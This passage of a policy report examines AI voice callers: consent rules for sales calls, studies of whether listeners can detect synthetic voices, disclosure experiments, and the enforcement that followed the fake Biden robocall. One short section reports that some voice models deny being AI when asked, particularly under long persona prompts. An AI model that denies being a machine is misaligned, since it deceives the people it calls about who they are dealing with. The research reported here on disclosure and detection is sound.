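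**What the broker must record.** A useful record would include the driver's number, what he said, the time, the business the agent was calling for and the fact that it was a sales call. It should also show when he originally consented, because another seller may supply the same lead next week. A click that predates his refusal does not renew his consent, though a new form he fills in next year might. An agent that hears "wrong number" should record that too, because the person who answered may never have consented.

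A vendor that runs the agent must pass the refusal to the broker, and the broker must pass it to any other company that calls or texts on the broker's behalf. The refusal also covers the broker's affiliates if the driver would reasonably expect it to. Companies sometimes fail to pass refusals on. The Money Source, a mortgage lender, agreed in June 2026 to pay $1.5 million to settle claims that it kept making prerecorded or artificial-voice calls to people who had asked it to stop. Gryphon AI reports that the lender's records documented the requests. The lender denied wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed a judge's final approval when Gryphon AI described it.

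The rule requires callers to act on a withdrawal of consent within a "reasonable time" of no more than ten business days. An AI caller whose software can block a number in seconds has little reason to take that long. A joint proposal from bankers, debt collectors and NCLC would shorten the usual maximum to seven business days. The FCC is accepting replies to comments on the proposal until 28 December.

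These rules don't require the broker to tell the comparison site, or the other brokers who bought the driver's details, that the driver has withdrawn consent. He agreed to all their calls with one click, but he has to refuse each broker separately, which may mean 20 requests if 20 brokers bought his details.

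## Whether people can recognise AI callers and whether disclosure helps them

The FCC's proposed in-call disclosure and the similar duty in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act are based on the assumptions that people often can't recognise an AI caller by listening and that knowing would change what they do. Researchers have tested both assumptions, though mostly in conditions quite unlike an unexpected phone call.

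### Telling a synthetic voice from a real one

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used for the fake Biden robocall, and played clips to 604 listeners online. About half the listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

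The other listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80% of the time, but rarely confused two different people with similar voices. Nobody had told them that some of the voices might be synthetic, so their situation was closer to that of a mother who answers the phone and hears her daughter's voice.

Earlier studies that Barrington and colleagues cite, which used less advanced voice synthesis, found that listeners were 70% to 80% accurate. AI voices may therefore be getting harder to recognise, although the studies differ too much for a strict comparison.

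The kind of synthetic voice matters a great deal. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, ran three experiments with 50 British listeners in each, using cloned voices and generic ones that copied nobody in particular:

| Voices in the experiment | Real voices judged human | Generic AI voices judged human | Clones judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
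| Real and generic | 81% | 41% | Not included |
| Real and cloned | 62% | Not included | 58% |
| All three | 72% | 39% | 70% |

The small gaps between clones and real voices were not statistically significant. A clinic's or broker's AI agent will usually have a generic voice, which listeners in October 2024 could still identify as AI more often than not. A fraudster who impersonates a relative needs a clone, which listeners could hardly detect. All three experiments used the same real recordings, but listeners doubted them more when they also heard convincing clones. As clones spread, real callers may find it harder to convince people that they are human.

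Both teams used short, clear recordings, and Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise. Listeners judging whether a voice was real knew that some were fake and had nothing to do but listen, unlike a person who answers the phone at work.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 listeners could tell AI voices from human ones in 16 clips that resembled scam calls. They were right only 37.5% of the time. Most listeners took three-quarters of the AI clips for human, and they took well over half of the human clips for AI. With so few listeners and clips, this is weak evidence that people do worse than chance. More worryingly, many were fairly confident in their wrong answers.

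### Phone lines and conversations

In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a phone line, which cuts off the highest and lowest parts of a voice, hides the flaws in synthetic speech. Over a simulated phone line, listeners heard a customer's question and then two versions of the same reply, one by an actor and one by a commercial speech system. The 99 listeners who judged which version sounded more like a real person chose the synthetic voice 19% of the time.

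So people who could compare the two voices could still hear the difference over the phone. People who get a real call have no human version to compare it with, so a synthetic voice would probably pass more often. Another 100 listeners chose which agent they would rather talk to. They picked the synthetic voice 36% of the time overall, and they picked one system 49% of the time, about as often as the actors. Some people can apparently hear that a voice is less human and still not mind talking to it.

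A conversation gives a listener more evidence to judge by than a single reply. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded volunteers talking with nine speech systems for up to about a minute, then had 397 people judge the recordings in an online game. The judges mistook the systems for humans between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

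The systems' replies made sense, but their even rhythm, flat emotion and shortage of "ums" and breaths gave them away. Those systems date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be harder to recognise. Li and colleagues also evened out the pauses, which removed a clue that a slow AI agent would give on a real call. Judges who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least. Younger judges did better than older ones, which matters because nuisance callers often target elderly people.

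None of these judges had to hold a conversation while listening. *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency*, published by the ADM+S Centre in May 2026, describes a Brisbane radio host who did. She took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who had rung to talk about property, was an AI. This is only one anecdote, but it involves a real cold call, which no listening study reproduced. People can recognise many AI voices, but not reliably enough to make disclosure by the caller unnecessary.

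### Asking the caller

A person who suspects that a caller is a machine can ask. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) measures how often voice models from OpenAI and Hume disclose that they are AI when asked. A longer description of the character a model should play made it less likely to disclose this, even when the description included no instructions on how to answer the question.

The researchers then added the instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked." OpenAI's model became more honest in speech under every set-up they tried, but Hume's hardly changed. A vendor that instructs its agent to disclose may still find that it denies being a machine. Playing a fixed opening sentence that discloses the AI would be safer than relying on the model to do so, and the person called would not have to become suspicious first.

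Barrington and colleagues suggest asking open-ended questions, because their listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips. In a small follow-up with 30 people, the median score was 56.7% for scripted clips and 76.7% for unscripted ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. This advice may work less well on an AI voice agent, because the unscripted clones spoke words taken from real people's answers, whereas an agent composes its own, and Li and colleagues found little wrong with what such systems say. A longer conversation gives the listener more of the voice to judge, but it also gives the caller more time to persuade them.

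### What disclosure does to a sales call

*Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by Xueming Luo and three colleagues, is the best-known experiment on disclosure and one of the oldest. A financial-services company's chatbots and human staff made highly structured sales calls to more than 6,200 randomly assigned customers. Undisclosed bots sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When the bot identified itself as a bot before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

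That is a relative fall, so if the insurance broker's AI agent called 20,000 people and 2% of them would normally buy, sales would drop from 400 to about 81. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, ended the call sooner and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The fall was smaller if the bot disclosed later in the call, or if the customer had used AI before.

Xu, Dai and Yan found a much milder effect in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*. A Chinese freight platform's chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers to offer them loads, with each driver randomly assigned to one of several scripts. Opening with a disclosure cut the share of drivers who responded by 11 percentage points, from roughly 85%. It had no measurable effect on the share who were interested in the load.

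The researchers also tried making the chatbot sound more human, with words such as "um" and "well":

| Script, compared with the plain undisclosed one | Change in response | Change in interest |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | -11 points | No clear change |
| Fillers and interjections | +7 points | +13 points |
| Fillers, interjections and disclosure | No clear change | +15 points |

A business can apparently disclose that it is using AI and still recover what it loses by improving the delivery. However, after introducing itself as "AI customer service", the chatbot called itself "the dispatcher". Some drivers may have missed the disclosure or thought a person had taken over, so a clearer script might have put off more of them.

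Both experiments predate callers that run on language models. As of early December 2026, no repeat with such a caller appears to have produced results. Disclosure laws are making such a repeat harder to run. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field trial of AI sales agents on websites, had every agent identify itself, in line with Californian and EU law. The trial had no undisclosed agent for comparison, so it cannot show how disclosure affects sales, and the paper still relies on the 2019 experiment for that point.

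*Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a registered trial in which a language-model agent would ring 8,000 customers of a technology company to arrange appointments. Half would also hear a sentence explaining why an AI was calling, for example that it could offer an earlier slot. The registry lists no results. The trial would help a clinic decide how to word its disclosure, but not whether to disclose.

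### When AI callers replace people

Disclosure did little harm in a large trial of job interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes how a recruitment firm in the Philippines randomly assigned 67,056 applications for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent always disclosed at the start that it was an AI, and added that a human would make the hiring decision.

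Of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to take a job and still hold it a month later. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports that the people hired from this group were no less productive. Only 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, although another 7% of interviews had technical problems.

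When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI. The set-up may have favoured the AI, because it rang undecided applicants itself and explained how it worked before asking them to choose. Some may also have chosen it to get an interview sooner. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people are put off by any caller that says it is an AI.

AI callers recovered less overdue debt than humans at a Chinese lender studied by Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* The lender permanently gave nearly all overdue debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to AI callers and passed larger ones to humans within six days. The researchers compared borrowers just above and just below that line, who should be much alike. After about a month, the AI callers had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue balance than the humans had. The gap was still about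 5 points after a year.

The lender also ran a randomised experiment with larger debts. For the first five days, AI called half the borrowers and humans called the rest. Humans then handled everyone. By the fifth day the AI was 12 points behind. Human callers then made up most of the difference, but a gap of 0.8 points remained on day 30 and barely closed over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had started with the AI were also more likely to miss later payments.

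On the first call they answered, borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on an AI than on a human, but they were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI that they would pay. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. The AI dates from around 2021, and today's agents might be more persuasive.

This is some comfort to those who, like the NCLC, fear that AI collectors will press people into promises they can't afford. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) offers similar reassurance, since its simulated AI negotiators conceded more than human ones. But the paper treats that generosity as a fault and proposes a way to correct it, and lenders would presumably correct it too.

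AI survey interviewers are usually compared with older automated phone systems, a lower standard than human interviewers. In *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) conclude from early field studies that AI interviewers already do better than these systems. They also report transcription errors, uneven follow-up questions and trouble recognising emotion. Three of the four authors work for the company VKL Research. Their conclusion gives Club for Growth's polling argument some support, but it does not show that an AI can replace a human interviewer.

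The people in the four field experiments differed in how far they expected a call:

| Experiment | Who received the calls | Did they expect one? | Did the researchers test disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines vs. Humans* | Customers of a financial company | Probably not | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Drivers registered with a freight platform | They had signed up for work, but not for a particular call | Yes |
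| Choi and colleagues | Borrowers behind on their payments | Probably | No |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Job applicants | Yes | No, the AI always disclosed |

Everyone in the table already had some connection with the business that called. The driver who filled in a quote form and then got a call from a broker he didn't know had almost no connection with that broker. An applicant who wants a job will put up with an AI caller to get it, so her patience is weak evidence of how the driver would react.

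### What a fall in sales shows

Suppose disclosure does cut a seller's sales by four-fifths. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to prejudice, because the bot was as effective as skilled staff when customers didn't know it was a bot. If they are right, and the loan renewal on offer was a good product, as Choi and colleagues imply by calling it attractive, then some customers turned down a useful loan out of prejudice.

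But the undisclosed bot may have sold loans to people who did not need them, as a skilled salesperson can. Purchase counts alone cannot distinguish this from customers' prejudice against bots. Researchers would need to follow the buyers and compare cancellations, complaints and missed payments with and without disclosure. Disclosure protected customers if it mainly put off people who would have regretted the loan, but if it put off those who would have been satisfied just as often, their prejudice kept them from a loan that suited them.

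Disclosure made more of the truck drivers drop out without measurably reducing interest in the loads. This suggests that those who left would probably have said no anyway, so disclosure saved them some time and the platform lost little.

People may also just not want to spend their evening talking to software, a reason that is neither prudent nor prejudiced. The FCC's argument that people are entitled to know when a caller is an AI applies to them too.

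A business that expects disclosure to lose it most of its sales has a strong reason not to tell people that the caller is an AI, so few businesses are likely to do so voluntarily. Rules also have to set the timing of disclosure. Sales fell less in 2019 when disclosure came late, so a seller free to choose when to disclose would wait until the end of the call.

People who know that a caller is an AI may still not know that it is steering them towards a particular product. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 people shopped with the help of chatbots, some of which steered them towards sponsored products. Labels modelled on those in online shops did not seem enough to make people aware of the steering. Similarly, an insurance broker's agent that says "I'm an AI assistant" has not told the customer which insurer pays the broker most.

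### When the caller keeps quiet

When honest businesses disclose that their callers are AI, people may be more likely to mistake a fraudster's undisclosed AI for a human. Suppose that of every 100 calls to a household, 90 come from people, nine from honest businesses' AI agents and one from a fraudster's AI. If the nine disclose, 90 of the remaining 91 calls come from people, so it would be reasonable for the household to assume that a caller who doesn't disclose being AI is human.

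Careful listening does not solve this. At the accuracy Barrington and colleagues measured, the household would have about a 61% chance of spotting the fraudster's AI, but would also suspect 29 of the 90 human callers. If the fraudster spoke in his own voice, neither disclosure nor the ability to recognise AI voices would help.

### Detection on the phone

Software on the recipient's phone might detect AI voices better than the recipient can. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) describes two approaches. One looks for a watermark, a hidden signal that the speech generator adds to the audio, and the other looks for traces that synthesis leaves by accident. Watermarks have the same weakness as disclosure because, as Barrington and colleagues point out, scammers can switch to a generator that does not add them.

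Software that looks for accidental traces of synthesis doesn't need the caller's cooperation. Barrington and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such methods beat human listeners in some respects but typically worked on recordings, after the call was over. Accuracy can also depend heavily on the software's training data. Li and colleagues found that nine general-purpose AI models were unreliable at telling humans from machines, while a model they trained for the task did well on their recordings. Girard and colleagues tested three programs that score how natural speech sounds, and all three rated the human actors below every synthetic voice. Those programs are not fraud detectors, but their failure is a reason to test any detector on real phone calls before trusting it.

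Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because so few calls are fraudulent. One that was right 95% of the time would wrongly flag four or five of the household's 90 human callers for each AI fraudster it caught. People might soon ignore the warnings, or trust a call too much because no warning appeared. The man who speaks through an assistive device would set off the detector whenever he phoned a friend.

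Analysing a call's audio on the recipient's phone would avoid sending it to anyone else, which would partly address the objection from Commissioner Simington and consumer groups to third parties listening in. But it would not show whether the caller was honest, because a clinic's AI agent would trigger the same warning as a fraudster's.

A disclosure rule could help with that last problem. If honest AI callers had to identify themselves, the phone could warn only about synthetic voices that had not done so. A fraudster could avoid the warning by disclosing too, but that would tell the mother in Georgia that the voice she took for her daughter's was an AI.

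## What enforcement has achieved since the fake Biden robocall

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received a call from what sounded like Joe Biden. The voice told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that they could not vote in both. The calls led to an FCC fine, a settlement with a phone company, a criminal trial and a federal lawsuit. Together, these give the fullest picture so far of how existing law can be used against someone who misuses an AI voice on the phone.

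### A $150 recording and 9,581 calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, commissioned the calls. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he emailed a script at 8:57 on Saturday morning to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician generated the voice with ElevenLabs' software and sent back two versions about 75 minutes later. Kramer's father paid him $150 on Kramer's behalf.

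Kramer had already approached Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays clients' messages to lists of phone numbers. He gave it a list of likely Democratic voters and told it to play the recording to both people and answering machines. He also chose the caller ID number, which belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was leading a write-in effort for Biden, whose name was not on the ballot. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a sentence telling people to call the same number if they wanted no more calls.

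Voice Broadcasting used equipment from Life Corporation, which is under the same ownership, and Lingo Telecom put many of the calls onto the public network. The companies made 9,581 calls in about an hour. The former party chair received the first return call at about 6:17 p.m. and ten more by 8 p.m. The chair left dinner to deal with them and spent the next day correcting the message for as many voters as possible.

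These calls played a fixed recording rather than using an AI voice agent that could answer anyone. AI made it quick and cheap to imitate a person listeners were inclined to trust.

### Seventeen days to find the caller

Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because he had spoofed the number. But by 31 January, the Industry Traceback Group had traced calls back to Lingo, and Lingo had identified Life as its customer. In its response to a subpoena, dated 7 February, Life identified Kramer as Voice Broadcasting's client. Kramer first publicly admitted his role on 26 February, three days after the magician told the press.

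On 6 February, the FCC also ordered Lingo to stop originating illegal robocalls. It told all other US phone companies that they could refuse Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act within 48 hours.

Investigators were lucky that each company in the chain identified the next one and that Kramer had sent his instructions by email. Even so, they did not learn his name until 15 days after the primary. A caller who used a foreign phone company or opened an account in a false name would have been much harder to identify.

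Four proceedings followed, each under different law:

| Proceeding | What the law punishes | Time from the calls to the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC against Lingo | Vouching for a caller's number without proper checks | 7 months | $1 million settlement |
| FCC against Kramer | Displaying a false number in order to defraud or harm | 8 months | $6 million fine |
| New Hampshire against Kramer | Suppressing votes; impersonating a candidate | Nearly 17 months | Acquittal on all 22 counts |
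| The League of Women Voters and three voters against Kramer and the companies | Intimidating voters; machine-voiced calls without consent; hiding who is calling | Nearly 21 months, to the recommended judgment against Kramer | $22,500 in damages from Kramer and a ban on similar calls; the companies settled |

### A fine for the false number

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for spoofing caller ID, and could have done so even if he had hired a human impressionist. It relied on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which required it to show that he knowingly displayed a misleading number and meant to defraud or harm someone. Inside Global Tech (2024) points out that the agency did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the TCPA's robocall restrictions. The two laws are easy to confuse because Congress put the spoofing ban in the same section as those restrictions, as section 227(e).

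Kramer told investigators that he wanted a New Hampshire number because people there would be more likely to pick up, which made it easy to prove that he had spoofed the caller ID knowingly. The cloned voice was one of several falsehoods that helped prove he intended to deceive. The FCC also cited his "misuse of AI technology" as a reason for a heavier penalty, but the violation itself was spoofing the number.

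FCC staff checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls to set the fine. The agency started from its usual $1,000 per spoofed call and doubled it because Kramer had acted deliberately and done serious harm. Applying the same rate to every call would have produced a fine of about $19.2 million. Commissioner Simington dissented.

The FCC did not explain why it left out the consent rule, but spoofing was probably simpler to prove. Showing a false number with intent to deceive is unlawful on any phone, whereas political callers may ring landlines without consent if they meet certain conditions. Under the consent rule, the FCC would have had to separate calls to mobiles from calls to landlines or show that Kramer had not met those conditions.

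The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million for giving A grades to calls from a number its customer had no right to use, then settled for $1 million. Lingo also agreed to check its customers and the companies that send it traffic more thoroughly. This may have been the most useful result of the affair, because better checks could stop other illegal callers too.

### The acquittal

New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that prosecutors in several counties brought the charges, which the courts combined into one trial. Kramer admitted organising the calls and testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI as his "one good deed this year".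 The jury acquitted him on 13 June 2025.

His lawyers also made narrower arguments, which Ramer (2025) describes in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the calendar and had not sanctioned the January vote, so the defense argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll to which the voter suppression law did not apply. On impersonation, it argued that Biden was not a declared candidate and that the message never named him.

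Ramer writes that the jurors apparently agreed, but juries do not give reasons, and some jurors may have believed that Kramer meant well. The FCC's evidence fits that explanation poorly. The morning after the calls, Kramer sent the magician a news story about them with the message "shhhhhhh", and the magician said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails.

If the narrower arguments did persuade the jury, other states can learn little about AI from the verdict. Few primaries have such a doubtful status, and a legislature could avoid the dispute over Biden's name by making it a crime to imitate a politician's voice in a way that would mislead listeners, whether or not the caller gives a name.

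### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters sued Kramer and the three companies in March 2024. It was the only one of the four proceedings in which the machine voice was part of the violation.

The plaintiffs resolved their claims against the companies first. They permanently dropped their claims against Lingo in March 2025 (League of Women Voters, *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice*, 2025). Two months later, the court approved an agreed judgment against Life and Voice Broadcasting (Free Speech For People, *Court-Approved Settlement Resolves League of Women Voters’ Robocall Lawsuit*, 2025). Kramer never appeared, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true.

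In October 2025, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire recommended judgment against Steve Kramer on all four civil claims (*Report and Recommendation*, 2025). His criminal acquittal did not protect him because the civil claims arose under different laws and required less proof. Judge Steven McAuliffe later accepted the recommendation, according to The Center Square.

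Each voter was due $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under two state laws on political calls. The court tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. The call had fooled none of the three, and all had voted, but they did not have to show that the scheme worked. The other recipients got nothing because the plaintiffs had not sued on their behalf. At the TCPA's minimum of $500 per call, Kramer would have owed about $4.8 million for all 9,581 calls.

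The TCPA ruling could matter to businesses that hire AI callers. Kramer did not dial anyone, but the magistrate judge held him responsible for what Voice Broadcasting and Life did as his agents. On the same reasoning, the insurance broker could not escape liability by having a vendor's AI agent make the calls. However, a Maryland judge questioned this principle in 2026, and the ruling is a weak precedent because Kramer offered no defense. The magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, and courts disagree on whether they can.

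The judgment bans Kramer from running deceptive robocall campaigns that intimidate voters in any US election and from sending misleading AI-generated political robocalls, according to the League of Women Voters. If he broke the ban, a court could punish him for contempt without a new law on AI.

### The same offence without AI

Wohl and Burkman's 2020 robocalls about postal voting did not use AI, but the FCC fined the two men about $5.1 million, close to its fine for Kramer. They also faced criminal charges, the Associated Press reports. The case shows that people could make a serious attempt to mislead voters without AI, and that the FCC could already penalise them for it.

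The agency took nearly three years to finalize that fine, in June 2023, compared with eight months for Kramer's. The AI voice may have sped up Kramer's case by drawing national attention to the New Hampshire calls.

The two fines differed more in legal basis than in amount. Wohl and Burkman's rested on the consent rule, and Kramer's on the false number. If Kramer had displayed his own number, the FCC would have had no spoofing case and would have had to rely on the consent rule. Club for Growth wants the FCC to exempt political calls to mobiles from that rule. If the FCC agreed, a caller who cloned a politician's voice but displayed a genuine number might avoid liability under both rules, provided that the call met the exemption's other conditions.

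### Fines that nobody has to pay

Kramer told the Associated Press after his acquittal that he would not pay the $6 million fine. In June 2026 the Supreme Court made clear that he does not have to pay unless the government sues him and wins.

The ruling came in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), a case about customers' location data. The FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million, and the companies argued that it could not do so without a jury. The Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one, but only because the agency's fines are not binding. The recipient may ignore a fine without accruing interest, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against them in its other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the whole case again, with a jury if the defendant wants one.

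In Kramer's case, the five years run until September 2029. As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued him, and there appear to be no reports that he has paid. The government would have a strong case, since he has admitted organising the calls and choosing the number. A court has ordered him to pay the voters $22,500, but the far larger fine is, for now, closer to an unproven claim.

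The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more recipients of FCC fines may now refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit, although litigation is expensive and a large company has a reputation to consider. Carriers that did pay are trying to recover about $200 million, and the FCC is resisting a refund to AT&T, according to Neenan's *FCC Not Interested in $57 Million Refund for AT&T* (2026).

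The decision also weakens the FCC's plan to fine phone companies $2,500 for each illegal call that results from careless customer checks. The $50 million fine in the broker example would be due only if the Justice Department chose to sue and won. Removal from the Robocall Mitigation Database is probably a greater threat to a provider, because it can close the business even if no fine is collected.

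Few robocallers paid their fines even before the ruling. The Wall Street Journal found in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208 million in fines for robocalls and related violations over about four years, of which the government had collected $6,790, or roughly $3 for every $100,000 (Harton, 2019). An FCC spokesman explained that the agency had to refer unpaid fines to the Justice Department and that many offenders were individuals or small operations. The figures are too old to show the current collection rate, but the FCC still depends on the Justice Department to collect unpaid fines.

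Gizmodo contrasted the FCC's record with that of the Federal Trade Commission, which had collected $121 million since 2004, and doubted that offenders' inability to pay explained the gap. Orrick (2026) puts the FTC's total from do-not-call violators at nearly $400 million by early 2026. The comparison is loose, because the FTC's totals cover many more years and include sales calls by humans. But the FTC generally has to go to court to obtain a penalty, so when it wins, it has an order that the defendant must obey.

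According to PolicyRisk, a Senate bill, S. 1025, would let the FCC sue in its own name if the Justice Department did not act within 120 days. It would also give priority to unpaid fines above $25 million, which is more than Kramer's fine. The bill would help less against companies that have nothing left to seize. Senator Ben Ray Luján complained in 2023 that a fined company often "dissolves and moves assets elsewhere" (Solomon, 2023, *FCC robocall enforcement does little to stop illegal calls, Senate hears*).

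### Did the system work?

Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC at the time, presented the Kramer case as a success. "We will find you and you will pay," she warned other robocallers. New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, expected the fine to send "a strong deterrent signal".

There is a fair case that enforcement after the fake Biden robocall worked. Investigators identified the caller in 17 days, without a law written for AI. The company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million and change its practices. The two companies that placed them accepted a court judgment, and Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, is now under a ban that a judge can enforce. Consultants who depend on clients may also fear this much bad publicity, whatever happens to Kramer's fine.

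Critics can answer that only the first half of Rosenworcel's warning came true, since the authorities found Kramer but apparently have not made him pay. The recording cost $150, and the calls took an hour, too little time for anyone to stop them. A jury later acquitted Kramer, who had admitted organising the calls. Someone planning a similar scheme could reasonably expect to get the message out before any authority reacted and to keep most of their money afterwards.

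The defenders of enforcement have the better argument about companies like Lingo, which needs other phone companies to accept its calls and so had to take the FCC seriously. The critics have the better argument about people like Kramer, who ignored both the FCC and the federal court and so far appears to have suffered little for it. Enforcement against the companies that carry and place calls is therefore likely to be a stronger deterrent than fining the people who commission them.

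### AI callers in ordinary business

Most businesses that use AI callers want to sell something or collect a debt. The cases against them raise the separate issues of whether the call was lawful and whether someone lied about the product.

The FTC's case against Air AI should not count as enforcement of robocall law. Air AI sold software that it promoted as able to hold sales conversations by phone in place of human staff. The FTC sued in August 2025, alleging that the company had misled the small businesses that bought the software about how much they would earn and whether they could get refunds. The FTC could win without a judge deciding whether an AI voice is artificial or whether anyone had consented to a call.

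Cases about the voice itself appear to be much rarer, and private plaintiffs have brought the most prominent ones. The Texas class action over a law firm's AI-generated calls began only in July 2026. The 2024 ruling on AI voices gave state attorneys general a simpler claim too, and by September 2024, 49 of them had agreed to work with the FCC on robocalls. But as of early December 2026, no agency appears to have won a contested case against a business for using a conversational AI agent to call people without consent.

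The FTC has sued companies that supply robocallers with older technology, such as dialling platforms and soundboard software, according to Orrick. Its Telemarketing Sales Rule covers anyone who substantially helps a telemarketer while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking the rule. A vendor whose AI agent sells insurance to people on the do-not-call registry could be liable on the same basis if the vendor ignored obvious signs that the calls broke the rule.

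The class action is still the main deterrent for an honest broker. A private judgment for $10 million is binding as soon as a court enters it, and the plaintiffs' lawyers have a strong incentive to collect because they usually take a share. An FCC fine of the same size would not be binding, and only the Justice Department could pursue it.

### Who gets caught

The FCC fines very few robocallers. It issued three final fines under its robocall and spoofing laws in 2023, according to Commsrisk. That year it received almost 58,000 complaints about sales calls alone. One fine can cover a scheme that made millions of calls, so the number of fines understates the agency's reach, but most offenders can still expect not to be fined. The FCC received 906,622 complaints about unwanted and spoofed calls over the five years to 2024, significantly fewer than in the previous report, according to In Compliance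 Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*.

Kramer, Wohl and Burkman were Americans already known in politics and easy to name in a lawsuit, unlike many fraudsters. At a House hearing (U.S. Congress, 2025), a speaker described charges against 25 people over a scheme that took more than $21 million from Americans in more than 40 states. Callers pretended to be grandchildren who had been arrested and needed bail money, or the grandchildren's lawyers. Voice cloning might make such a scheme more convincing, but the speaker's account did not mention AI, and these callers evidently succeeded without it.

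Other fraudsters work abroad, where the FCC's fines have even less effect. In testimony for a House committee, Rupy (2026) cited a Justice Department strike force that acted in April against scam centres in Southeast Asia. Criminal investigators can seize money and seek arrests there with the help of local police, but such operations take more time and money than a fraudster needs to open a new account and start dialling again.

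### The 2026 midterms

The consent rule for political calls to mobiles remained in force through the November 2026 midterm elections. Before the vote, Commissioner Gomez told the Associated Press that "dark money groups", which do not reveal their donors, had already used AI to attach candidates' likenesses to inflammatory comments, but she did not say they had done so by phone.

There appears to be no public count of AI voice calls during the campaign, and one is unlikely to come from the FCC's complaint figures. The agency sorts complaints by the part of section 227 that the caller may have violated, so a cloned politician's voice, an AI agent conducting a poll and an ordinary recording can all fall into the same category. Voters who mistook an AI for a human volunteer would also have had no reason to mention AI in a complaint.

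The New Hampshire calls came to light quickly because Kramer imitated the president, whose press secretary could deny the recording the next day, and displayed the phone number of a real person, who began receiving calls within minutes. A caller who cloned a county official's voice and displayed a number that nobody answered could reach as many voters without anyone reporting it.

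## Whether telephone rules can govern AI agents that contact people

Robocall law is designed for calls from companies or campaigns to private people. AI assistants have begun to reverse these roles. A homeowner can now have software ring several businesses for her, and the same software may also send emails, fill in forms and pay for things. Agent outreach is contact that an AI agent starts with people, by phone, text, email or chat, to pursue a user's goal. If telephone rules are a good model for agent outreach, they should give sensible results when an agent rings someone, and their provisions should have equivalents when an agent writes instead.

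### Which agents place calls

In July 2025, Google began letting people in the United States ask Search to call local businesses, such as pet groomers and dry cleaners, about prices and availability, according to Google's *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search*. A Google help page explains that the user fills in one form, Google calls several nearby businesses, and the quotes arrive by email after about half an hour. Google (2025) describes a similar service that calls shops to ask about stock and discounts.

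Google brought calling to its general-purpose assistant in November 2026, when it made the Gemini app's task mode free in six countries. In *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026), Google vice president Josh Woodward describes asking Gemini to book a car service. It found the two nearest dealerships, rang both at once, waited on hold and booked a slot in under five minutes. It disclosed at the start that it was an AI, and businesses can opt out of such calls. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the calls are available in all but five states. State laws on automated calls, some stricter than the TCPA, are a plausible reason for the exclusions.

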